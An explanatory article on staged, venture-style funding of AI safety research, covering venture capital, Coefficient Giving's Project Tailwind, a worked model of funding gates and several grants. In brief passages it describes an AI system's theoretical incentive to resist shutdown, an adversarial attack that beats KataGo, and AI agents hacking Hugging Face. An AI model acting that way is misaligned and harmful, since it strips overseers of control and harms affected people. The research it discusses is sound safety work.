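# Venture-style funding of AI safety research: staged grants, milestones and withdrawal of support

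## Venture capital, grants and AI safety research

Venture-style funding of AI safety research works roughly like venture capital for start-ups. Funders give small sums to many teams, then larger sums to those that make progress and nothing more to the rest. AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Philanthropists fund much of the research done outside AI companies, mostly through ordinary grants, though programmes such as Project Tailwind now offer safety teams money in stages. Staged funding works only if the funder can tell progress toward safety from work that merely resembles it. Venture capitalists have rough ways to judge a start-up's progress, but safety funders mostly lack equivalent ways to judge research.

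### How a venture fund works

A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and uses it to buy shares in young companies. Most of these companies have achieved little when the firm first invests, so it spreads small investments over many of them and expects most to disappoint. A company that grows raises more money in stages called rounds. Each round is usually larger than the last, and investors decide on each one separately. A pre-seed round might pay two founders to test an idea, a seed round might pay for a first product, and later rounds pay for expansion. A company that cannot raise its next round has to live on its own income, find a buyer or close.

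In venture capital, a few large successes pay for the failures. Suppose a fund puts $1 million into each of twenty companies. Fourteen return nothing, five return their $1 million, and one returns $60 million. The fund has turned $20 million into $65 million, but without that one company it would have got back only $5 million. An investor can lose no more than the stake on a failure, but the return on a success has no fixed limit, so missing the one big winner is a greater risk than backing another failure.

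Between rounds, the investor watches figures that the business already produces, such as revenue, customer numbers and the rate at which it spends its cash. Each new round also produces a valuation, or price for the whole company, often set by a new investor putting in its own money. These numbers can be misleading, because founders can raise revenue by offering discounts, and in a boom investors bid prices far above anything the companies later earn. Still, revenue is closely tied to the financial return the investor wants, and founders can't keep up a flattering account of the company indefinitely if customers stop paying.

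With an ordinary research grant, by contrast, a researcher writes a proposal, reviewers judge it, and the funder fixes the sum and the period before the work begins. The researcher reports after most of the money has been spent, so a disappointing report mainly affects the next application. An advantage is that a scientist with three years of secure funding can pursue an unexpected result without asking permission. But the funder learns late how the work is going, and a team that does far better than expected gets no more than it asked for at the start.

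### Venture methods in philanthropy

In 1997 Christine Letts, William Ryan and Allen Grossman proposed in the *Harvard Business Review* that foundations borrow from venture capital. Their article, *Virtuous Capital*, argued that foundations paid for programmes but neglected the organisations that had to run them. Venture investors, they wrote, commit larger sums for longer, work closely with the people they fund, agree on measures of performance and plan their exit. According to Sievers in *If Pigs Had Wings*, the article circulated through foundation offices and boardrooms and led some foundations to redirect money. *"Build Capital." Inside the World of Venture Philanthropy* traces several new organisations that followed the same idea, including Social Venture Partners, which began in the Pacific Northwest in 1997, and Venture Philanthropy Partners, which three business leaders founded in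 Washington in 2000.

In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Venture Capital and Philanthropy* (1999), a writer with years of experience in both fields called the comparison between them "seriously misleading" and predicted that the venture capitalist's tools would not work in philanthropy. Hardly anyone had the data to settle the matter. *The Construction and Evolution of Venture Philanthropy* found many articles on the approach in the popular and trade press but very little scholarly research. Much of the more detailed work came from practitioners who were defending, debating or teaching the approach.

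Holden Karnofsky applied venture capital's portfolio arithmetic to grantmaking in *Hits-based Giving* (2016), an essay for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He wrote that a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 premature deaths has the same expected value as a $1 million grant with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. A funder who accepts this can support work that is more than 90% likely to fail. At a 2017 Open Philanthropy event, Karnofsky described making ten big bets, of which nine fail "miserably and even comically" and one goes so well that the total return is still good. He compared this to how venture capitalists reason.

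Karnofsky did not adopt most of the control that venture capitalists keep over the companies they fund. His essay rejects the idea that a funder should demand strong evidence before paying, partly because scientific research is hard to test in ways that predict its success. It also recommends tolerating failure and backing strong leaders with few or no strings attached, whereas Letts, Ryan and Grossman had wanted foundations to measure performance and stay close. Staged funding of safety research tries to combine the two approaches, which is difficult because a funder who expects nine failures in ten still has to decide which teams are failing.

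The evidence for hits-based giving is also weaker than its examples suggest. Karnofsky pointed to the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the farm research behind the Green Revolution, and to Katharine McCormick's funding of research that led to the contraceptive pill. He conceded that survivorship bias might affect such examples, since people remember the bets that succeeded. The cases show that enormous successes can happen, but the method depends on how often they do. If the chance in his example were 2% instead of 10%, the risky grant would prevent 100 deaths in expectation and the safe one would prevent five times as many. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to count the hits and offered $1,500 to have it done.

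### AI safety research and the people who pay for it

The central worry behind much of the field is that AI systems might, in the words of Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, "pursue goals that no one gave them" and harm people in doing so. Teams approach this problem in many ways, and each has a research agenda, meaning a line of work and an account of how it would make AI safer.

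Some AI safety research is experimental. FAR.AI, a nonprofit founded in 2022, studies whether an opponent can make a capable system fail. Its researchers helped train a program to play against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. Amateurs could beat the attacking program, yet it won most of its games against KataGo by steering the game into a kind of position that KataGo misjudged. The result, which anyone with the software can check, shows that a system can be superhuman on average and still have a serious weakness.

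Other work is theoretical. An AI system whose only goal is to finish a task has a reason to prevent its operators from switching it off, because it could not finish the task while off. If the designers reward it for being off, it has a reason to provoke them into pressing the switch. Theorists look for a mathematical description of goals that would leave a system useful but indifferent to the switch. They produce definitions, proofs and counterexamples, and years may pass before anyone knows whether a given definition applies to the systems that companies build.

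AI companies and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute employ many safety researchers directly. Outside them, one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, dominates. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient. Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025, and it plans to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure is roughly two-fifths of the just over $1 billion that Berger (2026) reported for all causes in *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

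Smaller funders matter to individual teams. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI Safety Fund among the organisation's principal supporters for 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports the AI Safety Fund. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, lists "AI Resilience" as one of its three initial programmes.

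Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that the world has perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, argued in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that a shortage of staff to investigate grants leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that he could name five organisations able to put another $10 million to good use right away. Muehlhauser answered that some groups fall below Coefficient's bar at the margin and others are waiting in its queue. He also wrote that renewals already put special weight on scaling up the best performers, which resembles venture funding without the formal rounds.

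### How much new money, and when

Funding could grow a great deal because people who own shares in AI companies have promised to give away much of their wealth. In the most widely circulated estimate, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe calculated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If the owners spent 10% of that each year, they would give away $37 billion, which Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rounded to "$40-ish billion". That figure covers all causes, including malaria and animal welfare, and assumes that both companies list.

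Anthropic sold shares at $83 each in its initial public offering on 18 November 2026, and they began trading the next day. The offering raised $81.3 billion, making it the largest in history, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI has not listed. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), it now expects to list in the first half of 2027, and it has cut the valuation it seeks from private investors to $1.25 trillion after finding less interest than it had hoped for.

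Anthropic's listing alone put a market price on charitable stock that Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued at about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November. Roughly half belongs to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company endowed with 5% of its shares, and the rest is shares pledged by employees and the company's matching shares. The total leaves out a pledge by the seven co-founders to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, because the company's filing describes such pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

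Little of this wealth can be given away yet. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, as KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* noted, and the co-founders may have to wait until November. The Public Benefit Fund has published no timetable for distributing money, and no one knows what share will go to AI safety. At Ransohoff's 10% pace, $144 billion would provide about $14 billion a year. If a tenth of that went to safety work, it would come to $1.4 billion, somewhat more than the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient expects to spend on AI this year. The $144 billion also rises and falls with the share price. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concluded that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' market value.

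### No revenue, and nothing to see if it works

More money makes it more important to know which teams deserve it. Revenue helps investors judge start-ups, but it doesn't measure whether a safety team is achieving its purpose. Most safety teams sell nothing. A few have customers, but those customers pay for a product that works better today, which may have little to do with whether a much more capable system will be safe in five years.

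Success in AI safety research is also hard to measure because it would mean that a catastrophe does not occur. If ten years pass without one, the funded team's work may have prevented it, another team's work may have, the danger may have been smaller than people feared, or everyone may have been lucky. A vaccine trial can separate such explanations by comparing vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but a funder of AI safety cannot observe what would have happened if the team had gone unfunded.

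Lesser failures do happen and can be observed. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Coefficient had given Redwood $36 million the previous November. Berger, who was assessing his own organisation's work, told Smith that Coefficient's early bets "have aged really well". The episode is decent evidence that a company in difficulty found Redwood's expertise useful, but it doesn't show how much safer Redwood's research will make later systems.

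A funder that cannot measure safety directly has to use a measurable proxy. Proxies are often informative, but once people gain by raising a proxy, it tends to stop tracking what it originally measured. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. Suppose the manager of a telephone helpline wants callers to get their problems solved, and counts the calls each employee completes in an hour. At first the count is useful, because employees who know the product finish sooner. Then she starts paying bonuses based on it. Employees cut difficult callers short, the count goes up, and more people ring back with the same complaint.

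Start-ups distort their figures too, but their customers notice when a product is useless, whereas nobody plays that role when a safety team publishes a result that looks important and is not. FAR.AI's funding announcement illustrates the kinds of targets a funder has to work with. The organisation planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30, support at least 20 fellows a year and hold three workshops a year instead of two, all of which a funder can check by counting. It also aimed for three to five "major technical breakthroughs" by 2028. That target is much closer to what a funder would want to pay for, but somebody will have to decide what counts as a breakthrough.

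## Why funders pay in stages

A funder that can't say in advance what will count as a breakthrough can still limit how much it spends before finding out. For a $20 million project, it can pay the team $2 million, see what they do with it, and then decide whether to pay the other $18 million. The first $2 million pays for research and for the right to stop. Economists call this right a real option, by analogy with financial options, which let the holder go through with a deal later but don't require it.

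A gate is a point at which the funder decides whether to continue funding. Some gates fall between separate rounds, with nothing promised beyond the current one. Others fall within a single agreement, where the funder holds back part of the money as a tranche and pays it when the team reaches a milestone, a result both sides agreed on beforehand. *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts* (Bienz and Hirsch, 2005) found both arrangements, and mixtures of them, in contracts covering 464 investment rounds in 290 German companies. The choice depended partly on how much bargaining power each side expected to have when the company next needed money.

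The right to stop funding a project is useful only if the funder is willing to use it and learns something useful between payments.

### Start-ups as experiments

*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) shows how the option to stop funding can make an unprofitable project worth pursuing. In its example, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. It returns $100 on average, so an investor who has to pay the whole $110 at once should refuse. Suppose the investor can first run a test that comes out well one time in ten. After a good result, the project has a 10% chance of success, which makes it worth $1,000 on average, or $890 more than it costs. After a bad result, it has no chance, and the investor stops. Since the $890 gain arises one time in ten, the investor should be willing to pay up to $89 for the test. The test saves the investor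 from spending $110 in the nine cases out of ten where the project cannot succeed, although the overall chance of success is still 1%.

Investors seem to need such tests because they are poor at predicting which of their companies will do well. Kerr and his co-authors studied American start-ups that raised their first early-stage venture round between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of the gross returns. Some of these figures are estimates, because many sales and closures have no recorded price, but the researchers say the pattern holds under a wide range of assumptions.

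They also obtained records from a successful venture firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. Its partners had scored each company at the time of the first investment. The correlation between those scores and the eventual returns was 0.1, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 no prediction. The firm had scores and outcomes only for companies it funded, so its partners may still have been good at turning away hopeless applicants, but they could barely predict which of the funded companies would do well. AI safety grantmakers have no obvious reason to expect their first impressions to be more accurate, and they have no financial returns to check them against.

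It is harder to establish whether staging improves results. Using census records, Kerr and colleagues compared companies that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997 with others of the same industry, age and starting size. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed companies had closed, compared with 66% of the others. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed 364% as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the survivors in the comparison group employed only 67% as many as theirs had. This is consistent with investors abandoning many companies and investing heavily in a few. But investors may also have picked better companies to begin with or given them useful advice, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

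The option to stop also affects which projects a funder is willing to begin. Kerr and his co-authors describe theoretical work suggesting that organisations unable to shut projects down choose less risky ones. They add that some of the best venture firms have among the highest rates of abandoning projects. A safety funder that can stop after $2 million could therefore try an unusual research agenda that it would have to reject if it had to commit $20 million at the start.

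Staged funding depends on a cheap early test. By 2014, industry observers estimated that some internet businesses could be set up for under $50,000, down from $5 million a decade earlier, and many more people tried to start one. TerraPower, a nuclear energy company, could simulate the inside of a reactor instead of first building a plant for several billion dollars. Renewable energy producers often had to build at full scale before anyone knew whether the technology would be profitable, and venture investors largely stopped funding them after some expensive failures. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* argues that the cost of experimenting can change the direction of innovation as well as its speed.

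Research agendas in AI safety also differ in how soon they show results. A funder can find out fairly soon whether an attack like FAR.AI's wins games of Go, but theoretical work on off switches may have little to show after a year, even if it is going well. A funder that relies on early milestones will tend to favour experiments, whatever their merits.

### How venture investors stage their money

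*Team Production in Venture Capital Investing* describes staged financing as giving a company only enough money to reach the next milestone in its business plan. That amount varies widely. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) used a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies to study what leads investors to fund a company in shorter stages.

His explanation starts from a conflict of interest. Founders usually hear bad news before their investors do, and they may want to carry on because they draw a salary and like running a company. The investor is most at risk when a failed company would leave little to recover. A research company may leave only notes and a few unfinished ideas, whereas a manufacturer leaves buildings and machines that can be sold.

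The data fitted this account. Investors checked on companies more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, more research spending, and higher market values relative to the assets on the books, a sign that much of the value lay in future growth. They gathered information periodically and kept the option to drop companies that had little chance of going public.

An AI safety team spends nearly everything on research and owns little that anyone could resell, so by Gompers's logic its funder should review it often. But the investors he studied knew what they hoped to see, which was a company that could sell its shares to the public. A safety funder can review a team just as often, but it has no equally definite result to look for.

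Formal stages may also matter less to a funder who knows the team well. Tian (2011), in *The causes and consequences of venture capital stage financing*, found that investors located far from a company used more rounds, spaced them more closely and put less money into each. Staging was associated with a better chance of going public and better performance afterwards only when the investor was far away. Distance is a rough proxy for how much an investor knows, but the result suggests that a grantmaker who reads a team's drafts and talks to its members every week might gain little from adding formal stages.

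Venture investors also have powers that a grantmaker normally lacks. Between rounds, they can often replace the chief executive or push the company into a different line of business. A grantmaker can give advice, but if the team ignores it, the grantmaker's main remaining means of influence is the next payment.

### A worked example

The $110 example assumes a test that always sorts projects correctly. Real gates sometimes get it wrong, and a slightly larger example shows how much those errors cost.

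Suppose each team needs $2 million for a first stage (c1) and $18 million for a second (c2). One team in five (p = 0.2) is productive, meaning its work will make AI safer if it receives both payments. The funder values that work at $100 million (V). The other four will produce nothing of value, and at the start nobody can tell which teams are productive.

After the first stage, the gate passes a productive team with chance s and an unproductive one with chance f. When it passes an unproductive team, that is a false pass. When it ends support for a productive one, that is a false stop. The expected value of funding a team is then:

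**−c1 + p·s·(V − c2) − (1 − p)·f·c2**

The funder always pays for the first stage. With probability p·s, the team is productive and advances to the second stage, and the funder gains V minus the cost of that stage. With probability (1 − p)·f, the team is unproductive but still advances, and the funder loses the cost of the second stage.

If the funder commits from the start to both stages for 100 teams, of which 20 are productive, s and f are both 1. It spends $2 billion and receives work worth $2 billion, so the expected value per team is zero. A perfect gate would stop all 80 unproductive teams after the first stage, saving $18 million on each and raising the expected value to $14.4 million per team.

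A decent but imperfect gate might have s = 0.8 and f = 0.2. It passes 16 productive teams and 16 unproductive ones, and stops four productive teams. The funder spends $776 million and gets research worth $1.6 billion, a net gain of $8.24 million per initial team. Although half of the teams that pass are unproductive, the gate provides more than half of the benefit of a perfect one.

If the funder decides by coin toss at the gate, so that s and f are both 0.5, it loses $1 million per team. That is halfway between continuing with every team, which breaks even, and stopping every team after the first stage, which loses $2 million per team. The option to stop is valuable here only if the funder learns something from the first stage that makes its decisions better than chance.

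Now suppose that weak teams have learned how to pass the gate. Productive teams still pass at the same rate, but f rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so 48 unproductive teams pass instead of 16. The value per team drops from $8.24 million to $2.48 million. The funder might not notice for a long time that it is paying for 32 more unproductive teams, because it still has the same 16 good teams and the same successes to talk about.

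A gate can also be worse than chance. Polished demonstrations and a steady supply of papers might impress reviewers, and a team can produce both more easily if it avoids the hard parts of the problem. With s = 0.3 and f = 0.6, the gate passes six productive teams and 48 unproductive ones, and the funder loses $5.72 million per team. Productive teams fall from one in five at the start to one in nine among those that pass. If the funder realised that its gate was working backwards, it could do better by reversing every decision and paying the teams that failed, which would give it $3.72 million per team.

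### The price of each mistake

To see what a gate contributes, subtract the value of always continuing from the value with the gate. Always continuing means setting s and f to 1, which gives −c1 + p·(V − c2) − (1 − p)·c2. The first-stage cost appears in both expressions and cancels out, leaving the gain from having a gate:

**(1 − p)(1 − f)·c2 − p(1 − s)(V − c2)**

The gain from a gate is the money saved on weak teams minus the value lost through false stops. The decent gate saves $11.52 million per team and loses $3.28 million, for a gain of $8.24 million. The backwards gate saves $5.76 million and loses $11.48 million.

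Each false stop costs the funder $82 million in this example, while each false pass costs $18 million. But there are four unproductive teams for every productive one, so there are more chances for a false pass. Raising s by 0.1 is therefore worth $1.64 million per team, only slightly more than the $1.44 million from lowering f by 0.1.

Funders probably have a harder time learning from wrongly stopping a team. Venture investors see some of the companies they turned down succeed with other people's money. Bessemer Venture Partners publishes a list of such companies that it turned down, including Google. A stopped safety team is much less likely to find another backer when one funder supplies most of the money, and a team that has disbanded never publishes the result that would have proved the decision wrong. The funder can see when a team passes review and then produces nothing. A funder that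 adjusts its criteria for continued funding in response to the mistakes it can see may therefore make them too strict.

### The value of success is a guess

A venture investor eventually learns V from the price someone pays for the company or its shares. A safety funder has to estimate V, which is the most it would pay for a productive team's work if it knew the work would succeed. If the funder would give $10 billion to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, a V of $100 million means that a productive team lowers the chance by one hundredth of a percentage point. A colleague who believes the effect is five times larger should use $500 million, and no available experiment would settle the disagreement.

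The choice of V affects more than the size of the answer. It can change which policy is best. Expected values per team, in millions of dollars, are:

| Gate | s | f | V = 50 | V = 100 | V = 200 | V = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 1 | 1 | −10 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Perfect gate | 1 | 0 | 4.4 | 14.4 | 34.4 | 94.4 |
| Decent gate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 8.24 | 24.24 | 72.24 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | −6 | −1 | 9 | 39 |
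| Weak teams have learned to pass | 0.8 | 0.6 | −5.52 | 2.48 | 18.48 | 66.48 |
| Favours presentable but empty work | 0.3 | 0.6 | −8.72 | −5.72 | 0.28 | 18.28 |

When V is $50 million, even the decent gate barely covers its costs, and most of the other policies lose money. At $500 million every policy looks good, including the backwards gate, and always continuing beats the decent gate by almost $8 million per team. This happens because the cost of a false stop grows with V, while the money saved on weak teams stays the same. For the decent gate, the two are equal when V is $306 million, but that falls to $162 million once weak teams have learned to pass.

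This weakens the argument that enormous hits justify staged funding. A funder who expects a successful agenda to be worth billions has a reason to stop very few teams, unless the gate hardly ever stops a good one. If the decent gate stopped one productive team in twenty instead of one in five, it would remain better than always continuing until V reached $1.17 billion.

The formula, however, counts a saved dollar as worth exactly one dollar. At a V of $500 million, always continuing returns $5 per dollar spent, while the decent gate returns about $10 because it spends much less. If plenty of equally promising teams are waiting, a funder with a fixed budget should keep the gate and use the savings to fund them. The savings are worth less if money is plentiful and good teams are scarce. The exchange between Muehlhauser and Alexander over unspent money leaves it unclear which situation AI safety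 is in.

### What the formula leaves out

At each gate, the team has to prepare its case and the funder has to examine it. If each review took a grantmaker two weeks, reviewing 100 teams would take about four years of one person's time, which is a lot in a field with so few grantmakers. Preparing for reviews also takes time that researchers would otherwise spend on research.

Staging also interrupts the work. A team with six months of money left may lose people to employers offering more security, and it can't sensibly begin a two-year experiment. *Flexibility Versus Agency* (Roth, 2018) models this trade-off for start-ups, where raising more of the money upfront makes a project cheaper but gives up the value of waiting for information. In the worked example, committing all the money upfront would be as good as using the gate that weak teams have learned to pass if it cut the $20 million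 cost by just over 12%. Longer contracts and fewer interruptions could plausibly save that much, although nobody seems to have measured this for safety teams.

Delays have a similar effect. If waiting for decisions made the finished research worth 10% less, the value of the decent gate would fall from $8.24 million to $6.64 million per team. With the weaker gate, the same delay plus $1 million in reporting costs per team would eliminate the gain.

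A team may also pass the gate and then find no money for the next stage. Venture investors call this financing risk. Kerr and colleagues explain that sound companies sometimes fail to raise their next round because markets have fallen or investors have lost interest in the sector. Bigger payments protect companies against this, but investors then save less if they stop funding.

Parry (2025), in *Start-up Financing, Entry and Innovation*, used the funding histories of American start-ups that raised their first early-stage round between 2005 and 2015 to estimate that about 40% closed even though they were worth continuing. He estimated that half of those would have reached a sale or a stock market listing with more funding. These estimates depend on his model of how investors and founders behave, because no one can observe what a closed company would have done. The same model implies that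 12% of the start-ups still holding money from their last round should already have closed. Changing the size of payments mostly trades one kind of mistake for the other.

The early closures in Parry's model are false stops that happen because the next investor doesn't arrive in time, not because investors misread the evidence about a company. Projects that take many years are affected most, because they have to raise money more often. Biotechnology companies can sometimes avoid this by selling a promising early result to a large drug company, but a safety team has few equivalent buyers. If a quarter of the teams that passed the decent gate could not get their second payment, the value per team would fall to $5.68 million. A philanthropic funder can avoid much of this by setting aside the second-stage money at the start, which matters more when donors' wealth rises and falls with the share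 prices of AI companies.

The formula's largest omission is how teams respond to the gate. It assumes that one in five is productive with or without a gate, but researchers who know what the funder will look for may change what they work on. Suppose half of the productive teams switch to safer, more presentable projects, so that p falls to 0.1. The decent gate is then worth $1.32 million per team instead of $8.24 million. If the weak teams have also learned to pass, the funder loses $5.16 million per team and would have done better with no gate and the original mix of teams.

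A deadline might also have the opposite effect and persuade a team to drop a dead end it would otherwise have pursued for another year. Studies of how researchers respond to the threat of losing support give some idea of which effect is stronger. Either way, a funder that tests its criteria on old grants will learn how well they sort teams that had no reason to prepare for them. It may measure a false-pass rate of 0.2 and find, a few years after publishing the criteria, that the rate has risen to 0.6.

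## Staged grants and investments open to safety teams

A team can prepare for a funding gate only if it knows what the funder will look for. Project Tailwind, the AI safety programme that most resembles a venture fund, tells founders in detail how much money they can request and when, but much less about what would lead the funder to reject a second request. Some smaller programmes tie payments to progress or regular reports, while safety companies that sell shares depend on new investors to buy those shares.

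### How Project Tailwind works

Coefficient Giving was short of good proposals for new organisations in December 2025, when its staff wrote in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that neither they nor other funders were receiving promising applications for most of the work they wanted done. Its Tailwind programme, which opened in September 2026, looks for people to do that work through talent scouts, a bounty for successful referrals and pitch days run with other organisations. In *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving calls these people "philanthropic founders", meaning entrepreneurs who will build things that markets won't pay for.

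A founder first submits an idea. An automatic filter removes submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI or appear to be AI-written, and Coefficient Giving doesn't promise to answer all the rest. It invites promising candidates to write a proposal covering their track record, skills and plans. Especially strong candidates can skip the proposal and go straight to a short pitch meeting. According to the programme's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Coefficient Giving aims to decide quickly after the meeting and pay soon afterwards.

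The smallest round, pre-seed, provides $200,000 to $2 million over 9 to 18 months. It pays a founder to develop an idea, find colleagues and test the approach. People can apply before they have set up an organisation. Seed grants of $2 million to $20 million last 18 to 36 months and pay for launching and expanding an organisation. Scale grants range from $20 million to $200 million or more and have no standard length.

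A team that received $2 million in pre-seed money and then an $18 million seed grant would match the two payments in the worked example. But Tailwind doesn't require teams to start with the smallest grant. Coefficient will consider scale grants for brand new organisations if the founders are good enough, and a funder that starts with a scale grant gives up the cheap early test that makes staging worthwhile.

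Founders can also apply for the next round before the current one runs out. Someone who tries several ideas on pre-seed money and finds that one works can ask for seed funding within three months. This removes one drawback of staging, which is that a team ready to grow can wait months for its review. It also lets the team choose when the funder reviews its work, and most teams will choose a time when their results look good.

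How much this matters depends partly on whether a team can reapply after a refusal, which Coefficient's FAQ does not specify. Suppose it can, that reviewers start afresh each time, and that they pass 80% of productive teams and 20% of unproductive ones, like the decent gate in the worked example. With two attempts, 96% of productive teams and 36% of unproductive ones eventually pass, and the value per initial team rises slightly, from $8.24 million to $8.56 million. With three attempts, the figures are 99.2% and 48.8%, and the value falls to $7.24 million. The second attempt lets through enough wrongly refused productive teams to outweigh the added unproductive ones. By the third, nearly all the productive teams have already passed, and most of those still applying are unproductive. The results should be better if reviewers remember why they refused a team.

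Coefficient warns founders that they will have to "make progress with limited feedback loops" toward an outcome that is "nearly impossible to measure". Whoever decides on the seed grant will also find it hard to tell which projects are working. In its FAQ, Coefficient says only that founders can come back for more funding if the work is going well. The FAQ contains no criteria for refusing a renewal or information about what happens to a team that Coefficient turns down.

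Withholding the criteria for a second grant has some advantages. Teams can't tailor their work to criteria they don't know, and Coefficient may not yet know what a good first year looks like for a kind of project that nobody has tried. But it hopes to recruit founders from the staff of leading AI companies, who would be giving up secure, well-paid jobs for as little as nine months of funding without being able to estimate their chances of a second grant. And if Coefficient renews nearly everyone, outsiders won't be able to tell whether nearly all the founders were good or Coefficient just found it too awkward to refuse them.

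Coefficient Giving has meanwhile been making decisions faster. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Twelve days after first speaking to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million to help him set up a safety institute. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and building up the field, slightly more than in all of 2025.

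Quick first decisions suit staged funding. Kerr and colleagues studied venture partners' scores and found that the partners could barely predict which of their companies would do well, so another month of investigation might not have helped them much. Quick decisions are easier to defend when the first payment is small and someone reviews the team closely before making the second.

### The Resolution grant

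Resolution, an organisation formerly called Sequent and led by Geoffrey Irving, received Coefficient's largest AI safety grant before Tailwind opened. It works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and uses AI to speed up mathematical theory and experiments. In July 2026 Resolution announced the $160 million grant, which was confirmed six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs", where compute means processing power.

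These conditions concern Resolution's growth, not its research findings. The announcement doesn't specify how many people Resolution must hire or how much computing power it must need to meet them. The organization started growing quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported in August that Resolution had merged with Timaeus, another safety research group, and was approaching 30 staff.

Coefficient can verify growth conditions by counting researchers and checking computing bills, whereas a panel could spend months debating whether a theorem has improved safety. The conditions also keep Coefficient from paying for unfilled posts. Hiring may reveal a little about the research too, since good researchers have other offers and tend to look closely at an agenda before they join.

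The conditions also leave Resolution free to report bad news. Its stated aim is to make progress on alignment or to find out why alignment is hard, so a proof that some popular method cannot work would count as a success. If $52 million depended on positive findings, researchers who found such a proof would have a financial reason to keep looking for a mistake in it. Resolution has also looked for an operations chief who could help "sustain a culture of celebrating negative research results".

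However, Resolution could meet both conditions even if its research made no progress. Its salaries are well above those usual at universities and nonprofits, and will attract applicants however the research is going. Its need for computing could rise because an experiment succeeded and the team wants to run a larger one, or because it failed and the team wants to try again with more computing power. If hiring releases money, managers who are behind on recruitment have a reason to lower their standards.

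The conditional part of the grant is also smaller than the base, which is just over two-thirds of the total. Even if Coefficient withheld the entire conditional part, it would save only $52 million of $160 million. By contrast, the funder in the worked example spends a tenth of the money before deciding whether to continue. Most of the judgement about Resolution's research took place in the six weeks before the grant.

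Coefficient presumably reads Resolution's research too, and a sole funder can influence an organisation's work without a clause in the agreement. Later funding does depend on results, as Resolution plans to raise larger sums from several sources once it can "demonstrate success with semiautomated alignment theory and empirics", though it did not define success in its announcement. By then it may employ many more people, and a funder's refusal could close the whole organisation rather than end a trial.

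Conditions like these are sensible for controlling a budget but don't work well for learning whether an agenda is working. Coefficient could have attached a modest research review to the last $52 million and counted a well-supported negative result as progress. Marius Hobbhahn's proposal for scaling grants goes further by tying larger payments to evidence about the research method.

Some older grantees reached large budgets more gradually. Redwood Research, which received $36 million in November 2025, is now in line for more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, is getting a $68 million renewal over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving provided over the previous four years. These grants weren't called "rounds", but each larger one came after the funder had seen several years of work. That work doesn't prove the grantees made AI safer,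 but it gives the funder much more evidence to judge them by than a new organisation's plans would.

### Smaller grants paid in parts

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit in San Francisco, uses conditional payments on a much smaller scale. Its AI safety programme awards about $5 million a year, mostly in grants of $10,000 to a little over $300,000. The terms in Foresight's *Secure AI Grant* allow it to fund longer or more expensive projects in tranches, "with later payments contingent on progress". Grantees send regular, brief updates on their spending and their progress against agreed milestones.

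Foresight's terms at least mention the work itself. They don't define progress, so much depends on the milestones each grantee negotiates and on who reads the updates. An applicant can reasonably promise to build a piece of security software by June, and Foresight can then check whether it runs, but meeting the milestone probably won't show whether the software makes anyone safer. Each tranche is so small that a thorough review could easily cost more than it saves. Foresight's staff and outside technical advisers make better use of their time by studying the strongest applications before the first payment.

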